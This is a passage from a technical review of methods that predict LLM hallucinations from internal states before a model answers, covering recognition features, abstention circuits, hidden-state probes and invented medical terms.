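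The Arabic version was more sensitive to how strongly the features were activated. At normal activity, they raised the probability of the Arabic word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but at double activity the probability dropped to 5.2%. Doubling the activity did not cause a similar failure in a comparable Arabic test with the Eiffel Tower, so the sensitivity depended on the name. The model's top Arabic answer for the tower's location was Dubai, which suggests that a name can be familiar to the model in one language even when it gets the associated fact wrong.

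The test doesn't isolate recognition. Features specific to Jordan presumably include information about basketball, so adding them could supply the answer without making the model treat Batkin as familiar. The author also tested whether famous names share a small set of recognition features by removing 106 features that were active for three famous names and for none of the unknown ones. This had less effect than removing 535 random features. With so few names, the result can't rule out a general recognition signal, but it doesn't support the idea that recognition depends mainly on a small set of shared features.

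### Does the tendency to answer come before the refusal?

The Haiku study describes refusal as a default that known names switch off. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the reverse in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. In the ten models they studied, support for answering builds up first, and support for abstaining appears late and is often too weak.

The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from five families, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The questions came from three datasets, and half were answerable. One dataset contains questions that nobody can answer definitively, such as unsolved problems. The other two provide source texts, which don't contain the answers to the unanswerable questions.

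For each prompt x, the researchers compared the model's scores for its possible first tokens. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined a margin:

Δ(x) = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score of an abstaining token).

A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81. On the test questions, the models still preferred to answer 29.6% of the unanswerable ones and to abstain on 32.0% of the answerable ones. Since needless refusals were at least as common as unsupported answers, late, weak abstention can't fully explain the errors.

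The margin is approximately a sum of direct contributions from the model's attention heads and other components. Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component a multiplier between 0 and 1, then tuned the multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the multipliers towards 1, and separately towards 0, to find the components whose multipliers resisted being moved. These components made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

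The paper labels a component "commitment-promoting" if its multiplier stays high under pressure to fall, and "abstention-promoting" if it stays low under pressure to rise. These names can be misleading. Suppose a component lowers the margin by 2 on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones. It helps the model abstain when it should, so tuning keeps its multiplier high, and the component counts as commitment-promoting. The paper gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a component favours answering on every question but counts as abstention-promoting because it does so more strongly on unanswerable ones.

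This may explain a result the researchers call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of the test questions switched from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The AUC of the margin fell by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. The group clearly helps separate the two kinds of question, but it also seems to include much of what makes the models abstain.

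Strengthening the components has effects that better match their labels. Tripling the output of commitment-promoting components reduced needless refusals from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions. Tripling the output of abstention-promoting components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions.

At a hundred times normal strength or more, the first intervention nearly eliminated needless refusals, while the second left many unsupported answers in place. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that abstention signals are inherently weaker. But such extreme changes may break the model, and they count any response as an answer unless its first token is on the list of 17. Nonsense would therefore count as an answer, whichever group of components they amplified.

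The evidence about timing doesn't depend on those extreme tests. When the models correctly declined a question, the running total of contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then fell sharply. When they wrongly answered, it kept rising for longer.

This is compatible with the Haiku account, partly because the total counts only what each component adds directly to the output. Gemma's recognition features are in the middle layers and seem to work by influencing later ones, so their effect would appear in the total under the later components they influence. The studies also used different models and kinds of question. A question can contain only famous names and still have no answer in the text provided. Recognising the names would then push the model towards answering when it should decline, as it did with Karpathy.

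Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components. Its accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable questions was 81.4%, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, so the model's final preference loses information that its components contain. Most of the gain came from reducing needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. Since half of the questions were answerable, the accuracy figures imply that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%.

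### Could a gate read these features directly?

A gate could use the known-name and unknown-name features while the model processes the prompt, without generating the explanations that SELF-FAMILIARITY requires. Ferrando and colleagues didn't build such a gate, but they measured the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of songs that activated the feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
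|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

A gate that blocked answers only when the unknown-name feature was active would have let through nearly half of these songs on the Gemma models and about a quarter on Llama. Not all of these are clear failures, because some titles may have appeared in the training data as names of older songs or as ordinary phrases. A gate that required the known-name feature to be active would have let through between 6% and 22%, but it would risk a needless refusal whenever that feature stayed inactive for a name the model does know.

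Either gate should work best on names like Beyfortus, about which a model has learned almost nothing. Both could let through the false answer about Karpathy's papers, because they depend only on the name. Ferrando and colleagues took a step towards a test of the whole question in an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters. They measured features after the question but before the reply, excluded questions that the model declined, and looked for a feature that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature was also active on text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. By itself, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73, but a trained probe can combine many features.

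## Can hidden states predict a wrong answer from the prompt alone?

A probe can use every number in a hidden state, and it learns from examples how much weight to give each one. To build one, an operator collects questions with known answers and runs each one through the model. The operator saves the hidden states that the model computes while reading the question, then lets the model answer and marks the answer right or wrong. The simplest probe calculates

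p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for questions the model got wrong and close to 0 for those it got right. The language model itself doesn't change. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe can easily memorise its training questions, and only its results on new questions count.

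The probe meets the zero-resource condition only after training, because training requires questions with known answers. The operator also has to train a separate probe for each model, since the same hidden-state values can mean different things in different models. SELF-FAMILIARITY needs only a list of famous concepts to set its threshold.

### Probing a name or a whole request

Gottesman and Geva (2024) built a probe called KEEN that estimates how much a model knows about a named person or thing (*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*). The model reads "This document describes" followed by the name. KEEN takes the hidden states at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. It rescales each number in these states to lie between 0 and 1, averages the three layers and applies a formula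 like the one above.

KEEN is trained to predict the share of questions about a name that a language model answers correctly. For example, Pythia 12B got 67% of 12 questions about George Washington right, so KEEN should output 0.67. The researchers used 3,472 names with about five questions each. On names held back from training, KEEN's scores correlated with the true shares at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. A correlation of 0.6 means the score accounts for 36% of the variation between names. Some of the rest is noise in the true shares, because five questions give only a rough measure of what a model knows.

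KEEN's scores were usually too high for names the model knew little about and too low for those it knew best, so an operator would have to set a threshold from test results instead of treating a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of a right answer. KEEN also gives one score for all questions about a name. It may estimate that a model is right about Napoleon 55% of the time, but it can't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. The features for known and unknown names have the same weakness.

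Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, probed the whole request instead, by passing the hidden state at its last token to a small neural network. Their tests covered 15 kinds of task, including question answering, translation and summarisation, from more than 700 datasets. For Llama-2-7B, the probe's average accuracy was 84.3%, with 74.2% on dialogue, 76.9% on translation and 96.0% on converting numbers. When they asked Llama 2 whether it could respond accurately, it nearly always answered yes. The probe took about 0.05 seconds per request, while the model took 3.4 seconds to write up to 50 tokens.

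The labels probably made the task easier than it would be in real use. Ji and colleagues scored each response with three automatic measures, without human checks. They labelled a response good if all three were favourable and a hallucination if all three were unfavourable. Their rule gives no label to responses on which the measures disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest to predict.

The probe also missed errors about familiar things. In one example, it predicted that Llama 2 would correctly name a tough, flexible connective tissue that contains collagen. The model answered "ligaments", but the expected answer was "cartilage".

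### Learning from the error rate

A single yes-or-no label can misrepresent the risk of a prompt, meaning the total probability of the model's wrong answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore sample N = 10 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and use the share that are wrong as the label:

ŷ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N) / N,

where Zⱼ is 1 if answer j is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the risk is r, each Zⱼ equals 1 with probability r, so its average value is r. The average of ten such numbers also has an average value of r, which is what makes the estimate unbiased. Its variance is r(1 − r)/N, so it becomes more precise as N grows. Repeating the greedy answer would only give the same label again.

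Miftakhova and Zaytsev also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same ten verdicts has a lower variance. The order of the verdicts carries no information about r, so only the number of wrong answers matters. The share of wrong answers is the only formula based on that number that is right on average for every possible r. The proof assumes that the samples are independent and the marking is correct. If an automatic marker rejects valid paraphrases, the estimate will be too high however many answers the model writes.

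This target resembles one that Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022. Their loss for P(IK) has the same effect as training on the error rate of 30 sampled answers, although they trained the model together with the predictor. Miftakhova and Zaytsev leave the model unchanged, but making the labels still takes a lot of computation, with almost 85,000 sampled answers per model for the 8,456 training questions from one dataset.

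They also changed how the probe reads the prompt. Many probes use only the last token or average the hidden states of all tokens, which can dilute the signal from one unfamiliar name in a long prompt. Their attention probe learns a list of numbers q and uses it to weight the tokens:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hₖ), summed over all tokens k.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Tokens whose hidden states match q more closely get more weight. The weighted average, Σ αⱼhⱼ, replaces h in the basic formula.

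The researchers tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters: three from the Qwen family, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-4-E2B. They trained a separate probe for each model on each of three datasets. The next table gives the average AUC over the five models, calculated from the published results.

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model before it answers | 0.538 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
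| Probe on the average of all prompt tokens | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Attention probe, yes-or-no labels | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.622 |
| Attention probe, error-rate labels | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| Attention probe on the finished answer, error-rate labels | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.715 |

The learned weighting made a large difference on SQuAD and Natural Questions. The error-rate labels raised AUC by another 0.02 to 0.03 on average, with the largest gain, 0.081, for the smallest Qwen model on HotpotQA. For two other models on HotpotQA, the published AUCs for the two kinds of label are identical to four decimal places. Separately trained probes would rarely match so closely, so those entries may be mistakes.

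Another result makes the size of the gain from error-rate labels uncertain. In the main test on HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B's AUC rose from 0.601 with yes-or-no labels to 0.655 with error-rate labels. But in a separate test of how many samples to use, the AUC for the same model and dataset was only 0.591 with ten samples. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice dataset, error-rate labels reduced the AUC of the probe for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. The proof guarantees that the risk is estimated well, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will improve.

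Reading the finished answer raised AUC by about 0.04 on SQuAD, 0.07 on HotpotQA and less than 0.005 on Natural Questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the larger gain on HotpotQA to its questions, which require the model to combine several facts. But the gain also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, it was 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B and practically zero for the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

The AUCs overstate how much these experiments show about missing knowledge, because each prompt included a source text and told the model to answer from it. A model can answer a question about an unfamiliar drug if the text explains the drug, and it can get a question about a familiar drug wrong by misreading the text. Seo and colleagues cite SQuAD as a dataset where errors may come from misreading. The results therefore show that hidden states can predict some wrong answers, but not whether this probe would have caught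 the Skytrofa error.

The best layer to read also varies. Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers of Llama 2, while Miftakhova and Zaytsev often got theirs from intermediate layers. If an intermediate layer works well in a given model, a gate can block the prompt before the model finishes processing it.

### Hard questions or missing knowledge?

A probe may learn which questions are hard in general instead of which ones a particular model can answer. Seo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Llama-3-8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions in one dataset right but only 40% of those that required a number, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. Faulty marking can have the same effect. One dataset includes a question about which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and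 medicine. If many questions about people's fields have this fault, a probe can learn to predict a wrong answer for all of them.

To measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question, Seo and colleagues trained a second predictor that did not use Llama's hidden states. They used sentence-BERT, a small text model with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether Llama would answer correctly. Sentence-BERT represents the subject and form of a sentence well, but it is too small to store much factual knowledge. The researchers subtract this predictor's AUC from the probe's and treat the difference as the part that comes from Llama's awareness of its own knowledge.

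The table compares the two predictors on Llama-3-8B. ParaRel and Mintaka contain short factual questions, and Explain contains requests for a longer account of a named thing. In the rows marked "new subjects", the test questions came from subject areas missing from the training questions.

| Test questions | AUC from the question text | AUC of the probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
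| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new subjects, without yes-or-no and number questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The differences come from subtracting the published AUCs. For the full Mintaka dataset, the paper itself prints 0.085, which doesn't match its own figures.

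On ParaRel, most of the probe's apparent skill could be matched using only the question text. This seriously weakens any claim that a high AUC shows self-knowledge. It matters less to an operator whose users ask the same kinds of question as those in the training set. That operator could even use sentence-BERT to decide when to withhold answers from a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

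The probe's AUC exceeded the question-only predictor's on every dataset, but subtracting one from the other is a crude way to measure the probe's advantage. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a strong question-only predictor leaves little room for improvement. On ParaRel, that predictor fell 0.174 short of a perfect score, and the probe closed 35% of the gap. On new subjects, it fell 0.424 short, and the probe closed 30%. Seo and colleagues conclude from the larger differences on restricted versions of the datasets that probes use more information about the model when shortcuts are unavailable, but the probe's advantage didn't grow when measured as a share of the possible improvement.

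The question-only predictor also contains information about Llama, because it was trained on a record of which questions Llama got right. If Llama is weak on history, for example, the predictor could learn this, and the information would be useful in a gate. Subtracting the predictor's AUC removes this kind of information along with general difficulty. But a small text model may fail to detect hard questions that a larger one would, in which case the correction is too small.

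Another large model's hidden states provide a stronger control. Ji and colleagues tried to predict Llama 2's errors from the hidden states of Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. On question answering, the accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 82.6% from Llama 2's own hidden states. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on dialogue, 3.5 on summarisation and 3.8 on translation. Most of the signal was therefore not specific to Llama 2. Some of the shared signal may still reflect facts that Llama 2 lacks, since two models trained on similar web text will lack many of the same facts. Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small advantage when each of two models predicted its own successes.

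Gottesman and Geva's experiments provide better evidence that a probe can detect what one model has learned. For each of 20 names, they separately trained Llama-2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that name. On average, the model's accuracy on questions about the name rose by 0.16 and the score from their probe, KEEN, rose by 0.18, although the probe stayed the same. A predictor that reads only the text of a name would have given the same score before and after.

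The extra training also made Llama worse at questions about other names, which KEEN did not detect. For 85 of those names, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The information was still present in the middle of the model. When the researchers copied the hidden states of the name from an intermediate layer to a point near the end, skipping the layers between, accuracy almost returned to its original level. KEEN therefore seems to measure what the model has stored about a name. After an update, this can differ from what the model will write, which is what a gate has to predict.

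Other results in the KEEN study do not rule out the objection. In one test, a name's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views on a logarithmic scale, predicted the factual accuracy of biographies by the model Vicuna 13B almost as well as KEEN did, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.66. KEEN remained ahead in the other tests. Raw page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, far below KEEN, but they are a poor scale because a few pages get enormous numbers of views.

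Gottesman and Geva made another version of KEEN that converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and learns a weight for each. High scores for words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised KEEN's estimate. The researchers interpret these as areas where the model has a lot of knowledge, but a probe that gives higher estimates for politicians, athletes and films is also relying on the topic.

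Miftakhova and Zaytsev's controls are inconclusive. They show that prompt length is a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.60, but they don't test a predictor based on the prompt's words. Their HotpotQA sample contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, so a probe could score above chance by detecting difficulty.

### New subjects, tasks and languages

An operator can't collect training questions on everything users may ask, so a probe has to work beyond its training set. The change of subject reduced the probe's AUC by 0.185 on ParaRel and by 0.161 on Explain. Ji and colleagues saw a larger failure when they changed the task. A probe trained on translation classified only 37.5% of question-answering prompts correctly, worse than random guessing. A probe trained on question answering classified 65.1% of translation prompts correctly.

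Probes transferred better between similar tasks. Ji and colleagues' probe for question answering was 78.8% accurate on a separate dataset of questions with hallucinations marked in the answers. KEEN, trained on short questions, also predicted how factual a model's biographies would be, with correlations of about 0.6. Both cases involve recalling facts about named things, so the same stored information probably matters in each.

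Seo and colleagues suggest a simpler signal for new subjects. They tell the model to answer in one word, then average the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The operator can read these probabilities before the model writes anything, and the method has only two settings to learn from examples. On new ParaRel subjects, its AUC was 0.731, compared with 0.703 for the probe and 0.595 for the same calculation without the one-word instruction.

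The one-word instruction helps because a normal answer often begins by repeating the question. When asked to explain "Breaking Dawn", Llama gives a high probability to the title, whether or not it learned about the book in training. When it has to use one word, it favors "Twilight", the name of the series, which it must recall from memory. Combining this signal with the probe raised the AUC to 0.761. On Explain, where the answers are long, the one-word method alone scored only 0.623 on new subjects.

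The language of the prompt may matter too. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on answers in English or Arabic and tested them in the other language. Detection got worse for all six models, by widely varying amounts, even though the questions were translations of one another. This is only indirect evidence about pre-generation probes, because the detectors used hidden states and probabilities from finished answers. Token probabilities were generally lower in Arabic than in English, so the researchers had to rescale the measurements for each language separately. A gate that applied an English threshold to Arabic prompts could have the same problem.

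### Models that read images

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to eight models that answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns the image into a series of hidden states, which a language model processes together with the question. The paper compared probes at three points: the encoder's output, the language model's hidden state at the last image token, and its hidden state at the last token of the question.

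The study used 10,000 questions from six existing datasets, and GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer contained a hallucination. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a sample of 200. In the final layer, the probe's AUC averaged 0.873 across the eight models at the last token of the question, compared with 0.685 at the last image token and 0.694 for the image alone. At the last question token, the AUC was between 0.896 and 0.935 for seven of the models but only 0.614 for FastVLM-7B. Running the probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a typical answer.

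The result for the image alone suggests that shortcuts contribute here as well. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image reader's output predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.787, although it contains no information about the question and so can't show whether the model knows the answer. The prediction may rely on the kind of picture, because the six datasets differ in both their pictures and their difficulty. For example, one consists of questions designed to mislead the model. Kogilathota and colleagues split the questions at random into training and test sets, so both contained examples from every dataset.

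Two-thirds of the questions also needed a yes-or-no answer, and many were about things visible in the image, such as an object's colour. The average AUC was 0.863 on questions about object attributes and 0.694 on questions about knowledge and identity, which are closest to the Skytrofa case.

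## When does familiarity give the wrong verdict?

A familiarity score estimates how much a model has learned about the names in a prompt, not whether it will answer truthfully or can complete the task. A system that relies on this score can therefore allow a false answer because every name is familiar, or withhold a response because a name is unfamiliar even though the model could have done the task.

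### Familiar names, false answers

Suppose a user asks, "On which day of the week did Marie Curie defend her doctoral thesis?" Any large model can explain who Marie Curie was and recover her name from the explanation, so the familiarity check lets the model answer. Few texts mention the weekday, so the model will probably guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of error when it answered falsely about Andrej Karpathy's papers. Researchers have tried scoring the whole question with a trained probe, which works best when users ask about the subjects in its training set. Luo and colleagues planned to test finer "sub-concepts" in future work, which here might mean asking the model about Curie's thesis defence instead of about Curie.

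A familiarity check also misses popular misconceptions. Many texts describe Napoleon as unusually short, although he was about as tall as other Frenchmen of his time. His name will score as highly familiar for a model that has learned the myth, and the model will call him short every time. The adapted version of SELF-FAMILIARITY did poorly on TruthfulQA's questions about such misconceptions. A trained probe could in principle do better, because its training labels come from known facts, but it would have to detect misconceptions that weren't in its training set.

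Reasoning can fail even when the model has every fact it needs. To answer "How many years passed between the deaths of Mozart and Beethoven?", it has to recall 1791 and 1827 and subtract. It may get both dates right but answer 46 instead of 36. SELF-FAMILIARITY tests each composer separately, so its score doesn't reflect the subtraction. A check of the finished answer has more information to use, and in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's experiments it helped most on questions that combine several facts.

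A question can also combine familiar names in a false premise. "Why is ibuprofen gentler on the stomach than Advil?" makes no sense because Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, yet a model is likely to know both names. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study in which models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, although they had the information to do so. The researchers attribute these failures to excessive agreeableness and found that targeted training improved the responses. If they are right, a better measure of what a model knows wouldn't prevent such failures.

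### Errors on facts the model knows

When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Polar bear" with one prompt and "Arctic fox" with another. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues tried to separate such errors from missing knowledge in the 2024 models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B (*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, 2024).

The researchers gave the model three worked examples and collected six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. They classed a question as missing knowledge if the expected answer appeared in none of the six, and counted the fact as known if it appeared in all six. They excluded every question in between, so the results don't cover partly known facts. They then asked the known questions again with four kinds of altered prompt.

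| Change to the prompt | Known answers lost on TriviaQA | Known answers lost on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be entirely factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help in the voice of an invented persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story, with typing errors, about two students who only need to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

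The ranges cover the three models. The percentages are shares of the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, not of all its hallucinations. Even a check that identified known facts perfectly would let through 4 to 13 false answers per hundred of these questions with either of the first two changes.

The experiment may overstate the problem somewhat. The first three kinds of prompt came with one worked example instead of three, which could account for some of the errors. And if the researchers scored the altered prompts the same way as the original ones, by looking for the exact expected answer within five tokens, a wordy but correct reply would count as wrong. But the published examples are real errors, such as Mistral placing the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

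SELF-FAMILIARITY is particularly poorly suited to catching these errors because it extracts the names from the prompt and tests them with its own fixed wording. If three wrong answers earlier in the prompt cause the model to make an error, the test discards those answers before it computes a score.

Simhi and colleagues tested a simple remedy, an instruction before each prompt to give factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors from missing knowledge. The contrast supports their main argument that the two kinds of error need different treatment, because a new prompt can bring out only facts that the model has learned.

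It is less clear that the content of the instruction corrected the errors. In the first row of the table, the prompt already included an instruction to be factual and precise, and adding a nearly identical one corrected 17% to 34% of the errors. The researchers had selected these questions because the model usually gets the fact right but failed with one wording, so almost any second wording should correct some of the errors. They also report that other phrasings worked just as well. An operator who added the instruction to every prompt might therefore fix some errors and cause others.

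### Predicting those errors from the question

Simhi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate known facts that the model would get wrong from those it would get right, using the hidden state at the last token of the question. They report strong potential for predicting these errors before the model writes anything. Classifiers trained on generic pairs of right and wrong answers, rather than on the model's own behaviour, did no better than guessing.

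The main test used prompts that began with three wrong answers, which makes the result less relevant to ordinary use. A classifier could do well on such prompts by detecting whether the model is about to continue the pattern of wrong answers. A related test used hidden states from finished answers to distinguish correct answers, errors on known facts and errors from missing knowledge. Accuracy was 60% to 70% when the prompt included the wrong answers and about 50% when it was changed in milder ways. Guessing would give 33%.

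An operator would need to collect new training examples for each model. When the researchers compared pairs of models on facts that both knew, shared errors made up only 10% to 36% of the questions that either model got wrong. A list of questions that Mistral gets wrong is therefore of little use for predicting Gemma's errors.

### Answers that a model computes but doesn't give

Simhi and colleagues needed a second prompt to show that a model knew a fact. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, instead looked for the right answer inside the model as it answered incorrectly. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each about facts such as a person's birthplace or a book's author.

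For each failure, they converted hidden states from the middle layers into scores for possible answer tokens. They then compared the score of the right answer's first token with the scores of the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were right answers to other questions of the same kind. For a birthplace question, the decoys were other people's birthplaces. They called the answer readable if its first token scored higher than every decoy's.

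Between 23% and 43% of failures were readable, depending on the model and which of three decoding methods the researchers used. A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. A substantial minority of wrong answers therefore come with some trace of the right one, but different methods find it in different answers.

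A readable answer isn't necessarily one that the model nearly gave. Ruscio and Thompson measure how close it came at the final layer with a margin:

M = (score of the right token) − (score of the strongest other token).

A failure has a negative margin, apart from rare ties. The researchers edited the final hidden state so that its support for the right token matched the median for the model's successful answers. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. The edit isn't a practical cure because it requires the operator to know the answer. A strong enough push towards almost any token should also make that token rank first.

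Their other measurements are better evidence of what information the models had stored. Readable failures recovered less often than unreadable ones with a similar margin, and the gap was 7 to 16 percentage points with the simplest decoding method. When the models wrote the rest of the answer after the edit, which had effectively given them the first token, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right. In five newer Qwen3 models, the figure was 21% to 37%. A first token such as "John" fits many names, so decoding it is weak evidence that the model has stored which John wrote the book.

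The researchers also tested whether common words displace the right answer. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this average state tends to favour frequent tokens. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures.

The researchers also found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one prompt format produced the right answer and another didn't. They copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The result supports Simhi and colleagues' view that a model can have a fact available and still fail to use it. Copying the state isn't yet a remedy, because an operator would first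 have to know which format had succeeded.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In an earlier version, the researchers mistakenly normalised the final hidden state twice. They have since withdrawn that version's claim that different model families fail in different ways.

### Does rewording change the verdict?

SELF-FAMILIARITY should give "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Tell me Marie Curie's birthplace" the same score, because both prompts contain the same name. Rewording changes the score only if it changes which names the program extracts or how it ranks them. But Simhi and colleagues' results show that rewording can also change the risk of a false answer, so two prompts can get the same score even when one is more likely to produce a false answer.

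An alternative is to ask the question in several wordings and compare the answers. Luo and colleagues tested one such method, Self-Detection, as a baseline. Its AUC for identifying unfamiliar concepts was 0.765 on Vicuna but only 0.517 to 0.532 on the other four models. These results don't show whether it would detect a known fact that the model recalls under one wording but not another.

Invented names made of familiar parts also test robustness, because a model may be able to rebuild such a name from its words alone. Gemma's unknown-name feature did respond to some of these names, such as "20 Angry Men", which is encouraging. Medical researchers have since tested chatbots on many invented terms, some made of everyday words.

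### Invented details in clinical prompts

Mahmud Omar and a team at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the team submitted each case twice, once without guidance and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. The caution also included instructions for the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating.

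The study, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, tested six chatbots on 300 prompts. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* (2025), the chatbots accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. One described the non-existent "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. The caution reduced the overall rate to about 45%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from about 50% to less than 25%.

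Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5. The model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, but a mitigation prompt telling it to be careful reduced its rate to 7.67%. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these rates are mostly of historical interest. Before using such a prompt, an operator would also want to know how often it makes a model treat a real but rare disease as suspect.

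Nobody outside OpenAI could run SELF-FAMILIARITY on GPT-4o to check whether a concept-level gate would have caught these details, but we can work through the method's steps for some of the published terms.

The gate should catch terms like "Casper-Lew Syndrome". It looks like a name, so the recogniser should extract it. With the name masked, the chatbot's explanation describes something very like meningitis and gives no clue to the names Casper or Lew. "Black blood cells", another invented term, would probably never be tested, because the filter for common words would remove it. "Cardiac spiral sign" might survive the filter, but a model could explain it as a spiral pattern on a heart scan and then rebuild the name from that description.

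A patient case usually mentions several real conditions and drugs too, and these could raise the combined score above the threshold. Suppose a case contains three concepts that each score 0.96 and an invented test, "serum neurostatin", that scores 0.68. If the invented test ranks as the rarest, the combined score is 0.81. If it ranks third, behind two real diagnoses with more capitalised words, the combined score is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.84, the gate would withhold the answer at 0.81 and allow it at 0.92.

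Using the lowest score instead of the average would fix this. The lowest score gave weaker results on Concept-7's single-concept questions, but that matters little here because it handles one invented detail among real ones well. A doctor might still not want the system to withhold its whole reply because of one unknown test. The gate identifies the concept with the low score, so the system could add a caution about that term and let the model answer the rest.

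A later study, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), suggests that invented details in a question can do about as much harm as invented subjects. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 orthodontic questions. Twenty questions were about an invented subject. Another 25 were realistic questions with an invented detail, such as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones. The other 55 contained nothing invented.

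The researchers found errors that could change a patient's treatment in 29.0% of replies about invented subjects, 24.8% of replies to questions with an invented detail, and 1.8% of the rest. They take the similarity of the first two figures as a sign that the effect of invented content doesn't depend on how obvious the invention is.

That comparison rests on few questions. The study counted inventing the details of a non-existent protocol as clinically serious, but not describing a non-existent person or trial. The published rates for each subject area imply that 28 of the 31 serious errors involving buried details came from eight questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth. A different mix of invented items could have produced a very different figure.

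The models also often expressed no uncertainty when a question contained an invented element. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed uncertainty in 42.2% of its replies to such questions, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 8.9%. A separate check for unfamiliar terms could therefore help here, provided that it scored each term individually.

### When the gate closes without good reason

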